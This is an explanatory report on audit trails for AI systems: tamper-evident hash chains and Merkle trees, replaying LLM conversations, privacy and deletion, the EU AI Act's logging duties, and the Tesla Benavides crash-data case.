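A bank facing a complaint has a motive to alter its records, so the storage layer uses hashes to make alterations visible. Hashes are short codes like the digests that Azarang looked for in product documentation. The same content always produces the same hash, and even the smallest change produces a completely different one. The prototype uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 64-character codes. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 code.

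The prototype links the entries into a chain by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, ∥ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash.

Suppose someone at the bank edits the fifth entry in the table to say that prompt 7 stayed in place. The auditor's software recalculates h₅ and gets a result that doesn't match the stored value. If the person also replaces the stored h₅, the sixth entry's hash no longer matches, because it depends on the old h₅. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every later hash in the log. Inserting an entry, or deleting one from the middle, breaks the chain in the same way.

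In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested another hash-chain library by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries, 500 times each. The software detected all 2,000 changes. Nakrani notes that this result follows from the design and mainly confirms that the program works. The tests did not include recalculating the rest of the chain to hide a change, which an administrator who controls the log could do. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take perhaps half a minute.

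The chain is weakest at its end. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the final entry because no later entry existed to reveal them.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

If the customer takes the complaint to an ombudsman, an official who settles disputes between customers and companies, the bank may have to prove that the 9 May entry is genuine. With only a chain, the ombudsman would have to check every entry from that one onwards, and most would concern other customers. A Merkle tree makes it unnecessary to check all those entries.

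To build one, the software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries:

root = H( H( H(e₁) ∥ H(e₂) ) ∥ H( H(e₃) ∥ H(e₄) ) )

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the bank supplies e₃itself, the hash of e₄ and the combined hash of the first two entries. The ombudsman hashes e₃, joins the result to the hash of e₄ and hashes the pair, then joins that hash to the combined hash of the first two entries and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, the ombudsman has confirmed that e₃ is in the log without seeing any other entry.

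A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes can prove that an entry is among a million, and at 32 bytes each they take 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* compares the two methods for a log of 80 million events. A proof from a chain could take 800 megabytes, while one from their tree took about 3 kilobytes. Their tree can also prove that today's log is yesterday's log with entries added at the end.

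This precision makes the logs fragile. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) describes the failure of a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log had more than 65 million entries, and a single bit flipped in one hash. Repairing it would have required finding an input that produced the damaged hash, which is computationally infeasible, so Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting that log's proofs for new certificates. O'Brien found no evidence that the operator was at fault; faulty hardware or even a cosmic ray can flip a bit. A bank should therefore keep copies of its trail on separate machines, so that it can tell an accident from tampering.

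### Why an outsider should hold the latest hash

With either a chain or a tree, the bank can still rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash so that the result is consistent. To guard against this, the bank can give its latest hash to an outsider, who records it with the date. If the bank later changes any entry made before then, the recalculated hash will not match the outsider's copy.

Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* proposed ways to stop people from back-dating documents, even with the time-stamping service's help. A later paper, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992), explained that proving a document existed before a certain moment requires causing an event, based on the document, that other people can observe. Surety does this by publishing a hash in *The New York Times* every week (*Our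 Technology*), so a forger would have to change every printed copy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. Their recorder puts every 100 entries into a Merkle tree and sends the blockchain one 32-byte hash that depends on that tree and all the earlier ones. In their tests, only this outside copy could expose a "fork", in which the owner keeps two versions of a log that each look valid and shows them to different people.

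They concede that a specialist time-stamping company or public log may be simpler and cheaper if the parties already agree on whom to trust. For a mortgage complaint, the bank's regulator or external auditor is an obvious choice, so a blockchain seems unnecessary. A blockchain would make more sense if two companies' AI agents had dealt with each other and the companies trusted no one in common.

The bank can still rewrite anything recorded since it last lodged a hash. If it records one entry a second and lodges a hash every 100 entries, this window is 100 seconds. With a weekly newspaper notice, it would be seven days. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that lodging a hash every 100 entries would cost $6,885 for 100,000 entries on the Ethereum blockchain, but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Somebody also has to compare the hashes. Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody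 can detect tampering in a log that no one examines.

### What hashes cannot detect

Hashes protect an entry only once it is recorded. If the engineer had changed the prompt through a tool with no emitter, the trail would show prompt 7 still in place, and every hash would be correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder can't detect an event that never reached it. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the recording software was running unaltered. A cheaper check would be to compare the trail with someone else's records. If the model's supplier billed the bank for 52,000 requests and the trail contains 50,000, about 2,000 requests bypassed the recorder.

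A chain also doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when it was recorded. In the Python prototype, whoever runs the approval command enters the name of the person responsible, and a digital signature is optional, so an engineer could record an approval in a manager's name. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. This is a good idea, though a signature can't show whether the manager read the test results before signing.

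The date of the first lodged hash also matters. If the bank lodges nothing until a week after the complaint, it could have written the entire trail during that week. It could also delay a routine lodging while it edits recent entries, and the edits could go undetected unless someone outside the bank noticed that the hash was late.

### Rerunning the conversation

To find out whether prompt 8 caused the bad advice, the bank could run the conversation again with each prompt. It would need:

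- the exact model, identified by a hash as well as a name;
- the prompt and the conversation up to the disputed answer;
- the documents the assistant looked up, in the same versions and order;
- the results from any other software it used;
- the settings that control how the model chooses words, including the random seed;
- the versions of the surrounding software, and preferably the same type of hardware.

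Even with all of this, the model may give a different answer. Language models write one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services often give different answers even at this setting.

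The lab's explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, is that the load on the provider's servers keeps changing. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order in which it adds up long lists of numbers. Because computers round their results, the order can slightly change the total. On an ordinary computer, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The bank can't recreate the load on the provider's servers on 14 May.

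*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a paper by two IBM employees, measured how often language models give identical output when a financial task is repeated, with 16 runs of each test. At a temperature of zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in only 12.5% of runs. The paper also cites a result from Thinking Machines Lab, where a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at the same temperature. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work.

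The evidence that size is the cause is weak. The tests covered five models on more than one service, and 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the problem to how a provider runs a model, and better software can remove it even for a large model. A stronger reason for using a small model is that a bank can more easily run it on its own computers and keep an exact copy for as long as complaints can arrive.

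The bank doesn't need identical wording, because whether a mortgage is suitable doesn't depend on how the assistant phrases the recommendation. It would do better to run the conversation 200 times with each prompt and count the bad recommendations. If the model and everything else were the same, and there were 60 with prompt 8 and four with prompt 7, the change of prompt would almost certainly be responsible for most of the 60.

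This last condition often fails when the bank reaches the model through another company's service, because the provider may have withdrawn the model or changed it without changing its name. Khatchadourian and Franco mention a software error, reported by Anthropic in September 2025, that made Claude produce odd outputs only at certain batch sizes. A bank using Claude could have logged the correct model name and settings throughout and still seen only normal outputs when it reran a conversation after the repair.

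Suppliers could help by keeping their own trails. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier publish signed references to its private logs, along with hashes of its models, so that customers can check the connection without seeing trade secrets. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a stricter check. The supplier publishes a hash of the model it claims to offer, then records the scores behind each choice the model makes as it answers requests, at about 1 kilobyte per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, then reveals who they are and demands proof that the claimed model produced the answer. The supplier can delete the scores after a set period if nobody asks for an audit, so the method suits spot checks better than a complaint that arrives a year later.

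### What recording costs

Ojewale and colleagues argue, based on their prototype, that adding an audit trail takes little effort and leaves existing work largely unchanged. Measurements of the computing overhead are available for similar systems, including *CascadeLedger* (2026), which records how several language models jointly handle a request. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second.

| System | Time to record | Storage | Without the protection |
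|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | 22 µs per event | not given | 0.24 µs per event |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 µs per event | 512 bytes per event | 20 µs and 272 bytes per event |
| CascadeLedger | 240 µs per request | 1,168 bytes per request | not given |

Nakrani's figure is 93 times as long as it takes to add the event to a list, but this hardly matters when one step by a model often takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Agent Flight Recorder is slower on about one event in a hundred, when it seals a batch and signs the hash, which takes about 30 milliseconds and can happen in the background. Most of its measurements come from artificial workloads, although a small test on records from a real coding agent showed the same pattern with lower times.

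The audit trail also needs little storage. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events a day would take up about 19 gigabytes a year, though the full text of the conversations would add to this.

People's time is likely to cost much more. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that connecting a trail to all the tools a team uses can require custom software, that the extra discipline can slow development, and that reading complex logs takes time and expertise. The bank could answer its question from six entries only because someone had attached emitters to five systems and knew which entries to look for.

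### Privacy and deletion

Customers tell a mortgage assistant about their income and debts, and sometimes about a divorce. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often gives them the right to have such data erased. But an audit trail is meant to prevent anyone from removing entries undetected, and deleting one breaks the chain that links the entries together.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal details out of the trail as far as possible and recording basic facts or hashes instead of text. But a hash is not always a safe substitute. If an entry contained only the hash of a customer's income, someone could hash every plausible income until one matched.

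Agent Flight Recorder stores hashes in the log and keeps the encrypted contents elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. To erase an entry, the bank would destroy its key. The contents would then be unreadable, but auditors could still verify the chain of hashes.

However, the bank could recreate a key it had destroyed, because the software calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the bank would also have to destroy or replace the batch key. But the software calculates the batch key from a master secret, so the bank could recreate that key too. Giving each conversation a separate random key would be simpler. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining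 entries reveal about a person.

Crosby and Wallach offer another way to handle old records. The log's keeper labels entries and agrees on a rule for deleting some of them, such as those past a certain age. The Merkle tree retains enough hashes for the keeper to prove that it deleted no other entries.

The bank loses evidence when it erases a conversation, whichever method it chooses. It can still prove that the customer used the assistant under prompt 8, but it can no longer read the advice or rerun the conversation. The GDPR lets companies keep data that they need for legal claims, but the bank can't know on 14 May which conversations will lead to one. A mortgage lasts for decades, and the customer may not discover the problem for years. The most sensible compromise is probably to keep the text encrypted, restrict who can open it, and destroy the keys once customers can no longer bring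 a complaint. Some operators also have to meet a legal minimum retention period, such as the EU's for high-risk AI.

The trail also records what the bank's employees do. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers, and they want access to the trail to be limited and logged.

### Whether logs change what people do

Hospitals have for many years logged who opens each patient's record, and one hospital has run a rare experiment on using such logs. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating.

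The centre picked 219 of them at random and emailed them the same night. The email said that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. To keep the comparison fair, the centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
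| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

Of the 326 repeat violations in the group without emails, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, and 88 came within ten days. Many of the people who repeated a violation were apparently following one person's case, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's, and a single email was enough to stop nearly all of them.

The report's title calls the trial nonrandomised, although the text says the centre selected people at random. The statistics section describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must have come from another paper. One of the three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. For these reasons, a second trial at another hospital would be useful, but the difference between 2% and 40% is much too large to attribute to chance.

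The system recorded everyone in the hospital experiment, so the experiment didn't compare people who were logged with people who weren't. In the group that received no email, 40% did it again even though they were being logged. The improvement came from someone using the log quickly and telling the person concerned. A bank that keeps a perfect trail but opens it only after a complaint is treating its staff like the group that received no email.

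The result may not fully apply to an AI system. Hospital staff who look up a neighbour usually know they shouldn't, and they learn from an email that they have been caught. The engineer who wrote prompt 8 probably made an honest mistake, so a warning would have to explain what was wrong. The bank's software could do this by checking every prompt change against the approvals in the trail. On the night of 9 May, it could have alerted the engineer and the head of mortgages that nobody had approved prompt 8, five days before the customer used it. It could also have blocked the prompt from going live, which would not depend on anyone reading an email.

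No comparable trial exists for AI audit trails. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments on whether the possibility of an audit changes behaviour, and for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use the trails. A bank with many AI products could start by randomly choosing half of its teams to receive alerts about unapproved changes, then counting how many such changes each half makes over the following months. Unlike the hospital, it should immediately fix every dangerous change it finds in either group, because a customer could otherwise take out the wrong mortgage during the trial.

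## The European Union's logging duty for high-risk AI

The bank in the previous example decided for itself what to record. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to build in automatic logging, and both they and deployers will have to keep the logs. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already regulates, such as AI for robot-assisted surgery. Others are stand-alone systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The bank's mortgage assistant would probably count as high-risk only if it also judged customers' creditworthiness.

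The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest. No provider has had to comply yet, so there is no evidence on whether the duty improves accountability, and for now it can only be judged on its text.

### What the logs must record

The duty takes up three short paragraphs in the European Commission's *Article 12*. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to:

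- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the provider of the ward software described earlier had always intended hospitals to adjust the alert threshold, moving it from 0.10 to 0.15 would not be a substantial modification, even though that change is why the nurse received no alert. Anyone arguing that the log should record the change would have to rely on the monitoring purposes.

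Article 12 lists what logs must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a police database. The log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data behind each match, and the identity of the people who verified the results.

An investigator could use such a log to find out who checked a wrongful match and to look at the same image. Measuring how well the system works would be harder. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 faces in a day and reports 20 matches, 15 of them wrong. An auditor could check the 20 images and find that 75% of the matches were wrong. But the minimum list does not include the number of faces scanned, so the auditor might not be able to calculate that the system had wrongly matched about 0.03% of passers-by. Leaving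 out images of people who did not match is good for privacy, but a count of the faces scanned would not identify anyone.

Police who use such a system to search recorded footage have further duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must document each use in the police file, show it to the supervising authorities on request, and send them an annual report. Few other parts of the Act guarantee that someone outside an organisation regularly receives information about how it uses a system.

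### Keeping the logs and the documentation

*Article 19*, as reproduced on the law firm site activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs "under their control" for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty and also requires them to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

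The provider must also write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* first lists the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the versions of other relevant software. *Recital 71*, part of the Act's introduction, adds the algorithms, the data, the system's limitations, and how the provider trained and tested it. The documentation covers much of what a model card does, but it is meant for regulators and the bodies that assess products before sale. Providers must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

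The logs and the documentation are more useful together. If a log records that version 5.1 produced a result, the documentation should describe how the provider tested that version. But the log may be gone six months later, leaving only the documentation.

### A refused benefit

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

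Suppose a city uses AI to assess applications for housing benefit, which is available to people earning less than €2,000 a month. An applicant earns €1,400, but a fault in the tax data counts the wage twice and the system receives €2,800. It recommends refusal, and a caseworker agrees.

A basic log might show that version 5.1 processed a case at 10:42 on 3 March, recommended refusal and reported no errors. It might also show that the share of refusals that week was normal. The provider could plausibly argue that such a log serves all three purposes of Article 12. But the city could not use it to tell the applicant about the €2,800, the one fact the applicant needs to get the decision corrected.

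| What the applicant needs to know | Does Article 12 clearly require it in the log? | Where else the city might find it |
|---|---|---|
| That the city used AI | No | The notice that Article 26 requires deployers to give |
| The income figure the system used | No | The case file, if it stored the same figure |
| The system's recommendation | No, though most logs would probably have it | The case file |
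| How the income affected the recommendation | No | The documentation, or a rerun |
| Why the caseworker agreed | No | The caseworker's notes |

Article 12 can arguably be read more broadly. Wrongly refusing someone housing benefit could violate a fundamental right, and the city can hardly identify such situations without the inputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide supports this reading, because it lists finding the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour under the first purpose. However, Article 12 explicitly requires logging some input data for remote biometric identification, so a provider that wants to log less can reasonably argue that lawmakers chose not to require it for other uses.

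The explanation will probably need more than a basic log contains. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, discusses a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A woman couldn't get a phone contract because an algorithm judged her financially unreliable, and the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets among other reasons. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. BEUC argues that explanations under Article 86 should meet the same standard and include the specific personal data used and how it led to the outcome.

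If the court agrees, the city could comply with every logging rule and still be unable to give a lawful explanation, because the provider decides what the system can log and the city, as the deployer, has to explain the decision. Article 12 gives three purposes for logging, and explaining a decision to the person affected is not one of them. The city can reduce the problem by requiring the provider, in the purchase contract, to log each applicant's inputs and the system's output. It could then rerun the case with an income of €1,400 to see whether the recommendation changed, if version 5.1 was still available.

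Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR contains a similar right. Article 86 could still matter in the housing case, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, and the city could say that its caseworker made this one.

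### The new timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amending law, confirms the new dates. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the logging duty would have started for stand-alone systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as benefit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
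| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers justified the delay mainly by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. Both reasons are fair, since a provider can't easily build the right log before anyone has settled what it should contain.

Many systems will have longer to comply. The duties won't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If a provider has sold even one unit by then, it can go on selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private companies have no final deadline. A lender could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the required logs. This gives providers an incentive to launch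 early and then avoid improving the design, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

Some products may never come directly under Article 12. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission can also limit the logging duty for other products, such as medical devices, where existing law protects people at least as well.

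It is less clear when Article 86 applies. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right to an explanation would apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains this right, and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps that date as the general rule. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is another obstacle. Unlike the GDPR right, which is already in force, Article 86 probably can't help an applicant refused housing benefit today, though a court might disagree.

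### The logging standards

A provider that follows an official European standard can be presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. For logging, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted prEN 18229-1. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that they sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June. Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither was finished.

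The European draft may not settle what the city should log. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", so it has to suit exam scoring as well as benefits. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by the German standards body, lists the draft from €90.50, so an applicant who wanted to know what the city should have recorded would have to buy the standard or find someone who had.

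### Vague contents and short retention

The most common criticism of Article 12 is that it does not list what to record. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on this. Because the article covers everything from CV sorting to surgical robots, any single list would be useless for some systems. But the Act already has a separate list for remote biometric identification, and it could have another for decisions about individuals, covering the inputs, the output, the system version and the person who made the decision. Storing these would create a privacy risk, since a city's benefits log would contain people's incomes and family circumstances, but the city usually has to keep that information in its case files anyway.

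The six-month minimum is also short. Someone refused a benefit in March may not reach an appeal until October, when the log could be gone. By comparison, the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office up to five years after an infringement to fine the companies it supervises. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose. On a sensible reading, a benefits office would have to keep its logs until applicants could no longer appeal. But the Act does not state this, and an office under pressure to delete personal data may choose the shortest period it can defend.

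The phrase "under their control" could leave another gap, because a city whose supplier runs the software may store no logs itself. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system often outlasts the contract with the company that logs it. When that contract ends, the city may lose access to the records it needs to explain past decisions.

### Who can demand the logs

The organisation that holds the logs may also have made the mistake. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require the logs to be tamper-evident, and Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation from the city but not to the log. An applicant who suspects that the explanation is wrong therefore needs help from someone with the power to check it.

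Deployers must cooperate with the authorities. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Omnibus lets the Office enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion a year in turnover, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

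A city's housing department would usually answer to a national authority instead. BEUC wants official guidelines to set out a process in which the applicant first asks for an explanation, then complains to that authority if the explanation suggests a violation. It warns that without clear guidelines, the right to an explanation could become "a purely formal obligation". If the explanation left out the €2,800, the applicant would have little reason to complain and the authority would have little reason to open the log.

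Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the national authority for records they need that are kept under the Act, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body could then compare thousands of housing decisions and find, for example, that the tax fault mostly affected people with two jobs, which no applicant could discover from a single explanation. But the comparison would work only if the logs included the income figures and the city still had the logs, because an order to preserve data cannot recover logs that have already been deleted.

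## Crash data from cars with driving automation

The EU's logging duty has not yet been tested in a real dispute, but cars have recorded data automatically for decades. After several serious crashes involving driving automation, courts and regulators have had to work out who held the data and whether the holder had handed over all of it.

### What a car records

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, usually built into the airbag controller. It holds a few seconds of readings, constantly replacing the oldest, and saves them when it detects a crash. Federal rules let carmakers decide whether to fit one, but any recorder must store a minimum set of data, including the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the driver was braking. The standard recording has covered the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic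 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, decided to extend this to 20 seconds in future cars, with ten readings a second.

At 62 mph, a car travels about 45 feet between readings taken half a second apart. An investigator can tell from these readings that the driver never braked, but not what the car's cameras detected. The federal list doesn't include whether the automation was on.

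UN Regulation 157 fills that gap for some cars, though not in the United States. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let drivers stop watching the road until the car prompts them to take over. The regulation requires these cars to have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records the time whenever the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The system also records a reason for some events and identifies the software version.

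Suppose the car asks the driver to take over at 18:14:31, the driver does so at 18:14:37, and the car hits a barrier at 18:14:40. The driver was in control at impact, but had been for only three seconds. A court would want to know why the car had not asked sooner. The stored data can't show why, because the regulation doesn't require images or a list of the objects the software detected.

For that, an investigator needs the sensor logs that companies keep for their own engineers. These can include camera and radar data, the objects the software identified, the path it planned and the commands it sent to the brakes.

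| Record | What it can establish | Can it explain a software decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedal use and the force of the crash | No |
| Storage system under UN Regulation 157 | Whether the driver or the car was in control, and when | No, apart from a brief reason for some events |
| Company's sensor log | What the software detected, predicted and planned | Often, if the investigator also knows the software's rules |

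### The missing snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

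The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla normally gets crash data. After a crash, the car's computer gathers the relevant data into a package called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's system unpacks the files, spreads them across its servers and indexes them by the car's Autopilot computer and by the trip. Tesla can then make an "augmented video" showing what the car's systems were detecting and doing.

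The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and this video in May 2023. Tesla handed over footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it had searched for the snapshot under both index numbers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent it.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, reconstructed what happened from testimony and court records. The car uploaded the snapshot immediately after the crash, and Tesla's server sent an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla later probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database.

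The police had an early chance to find the data. Two months after this crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator had to take the car's media unit and Autopilot unit to a Tesla service centre, whereas air crash investigators can read a flight recorder in their own laboratory. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and warned that it was corrupted. The technician later testified that the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot, was never switched on, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it. Whether the unit was switched on matters because doing so can start a software update, which could overwrite data that the car has marked for deletion.

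The plaintiffs obtained both units from the police in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to check its contents. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas, strongly objected. That October, greentheonly opened a forensic copy, an exact duplicate that leaves the original untouched, and within minutes found the data and the confirmation that Tesla had received it. The confirmation served the same purpose as a hash lodged with an outsider, because it recorded the upload somewhere Tesla didn't control.

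Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data willfully or tried to destroy it, but she found the company negligent. She refused to punish it by deciding the case against it, and instead ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data, including their lawyers' and experts' fees.

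If Tesla searched honestly and still missed the record of a fatal crash on its own servers, then a company's statement that it has no data is weak evidence that none exists. In a separate Florida case, a judge did find that Tesla had acted willfully or with deliberate disregard of two orders to produce documents (CleanTechnica, 2025).

The data recovery may also be hard to repeat. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that recovering the data from a similar crash would now be impossible.

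### What the snapshot showed

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists facts both sides accepted before the trial. On that road, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes.

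The table combines times from the court's order with distances from the annotated video that the jury saw, converted into seconds at 62 mph.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 seconds | A visual alert tells McGee that the cruise control will not brake |
| About 1.9 seconds (170 feet) | The software detects a vehicle |
| About 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborts, with a visual alert |
| About 1.3 seconds (116 feet) | The software detects a pedestrian |

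Both sides thought the data helped them. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Smith told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at his speed.

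How much a warning would have helped depends on how early the car could have given it. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 160 feet to stop. If the first detection came at 170 feet, even instant automatic braking would barely have stopped the car in time, and a driver with his head down would have had less than two seconds to respond to a chime. But the plaintiffs also said other log data showed that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. That would have allowed almost four seconds, enough time for a warning to make a difference.

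The data did not fully explain the software's behaviour. They showed when Autopilot aborted but not why. The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Even the plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, had not said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have triggered.

Tesla might have prevented the crash by acting on its older records of McGee's driving. In the three months he owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, often less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the trip when he crashed, he had had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Like the hospital employees who kept opening a patient's record until they got an email, McGee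 carried on because the logging had no lasting consequence for him. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, thought that if a later Tesla recall had applied then, it would probably have suspended him from Autopilot that day.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). It awarded compensatory damages of $70 million to Angulo and $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla owed a third of that, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company:

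0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately.

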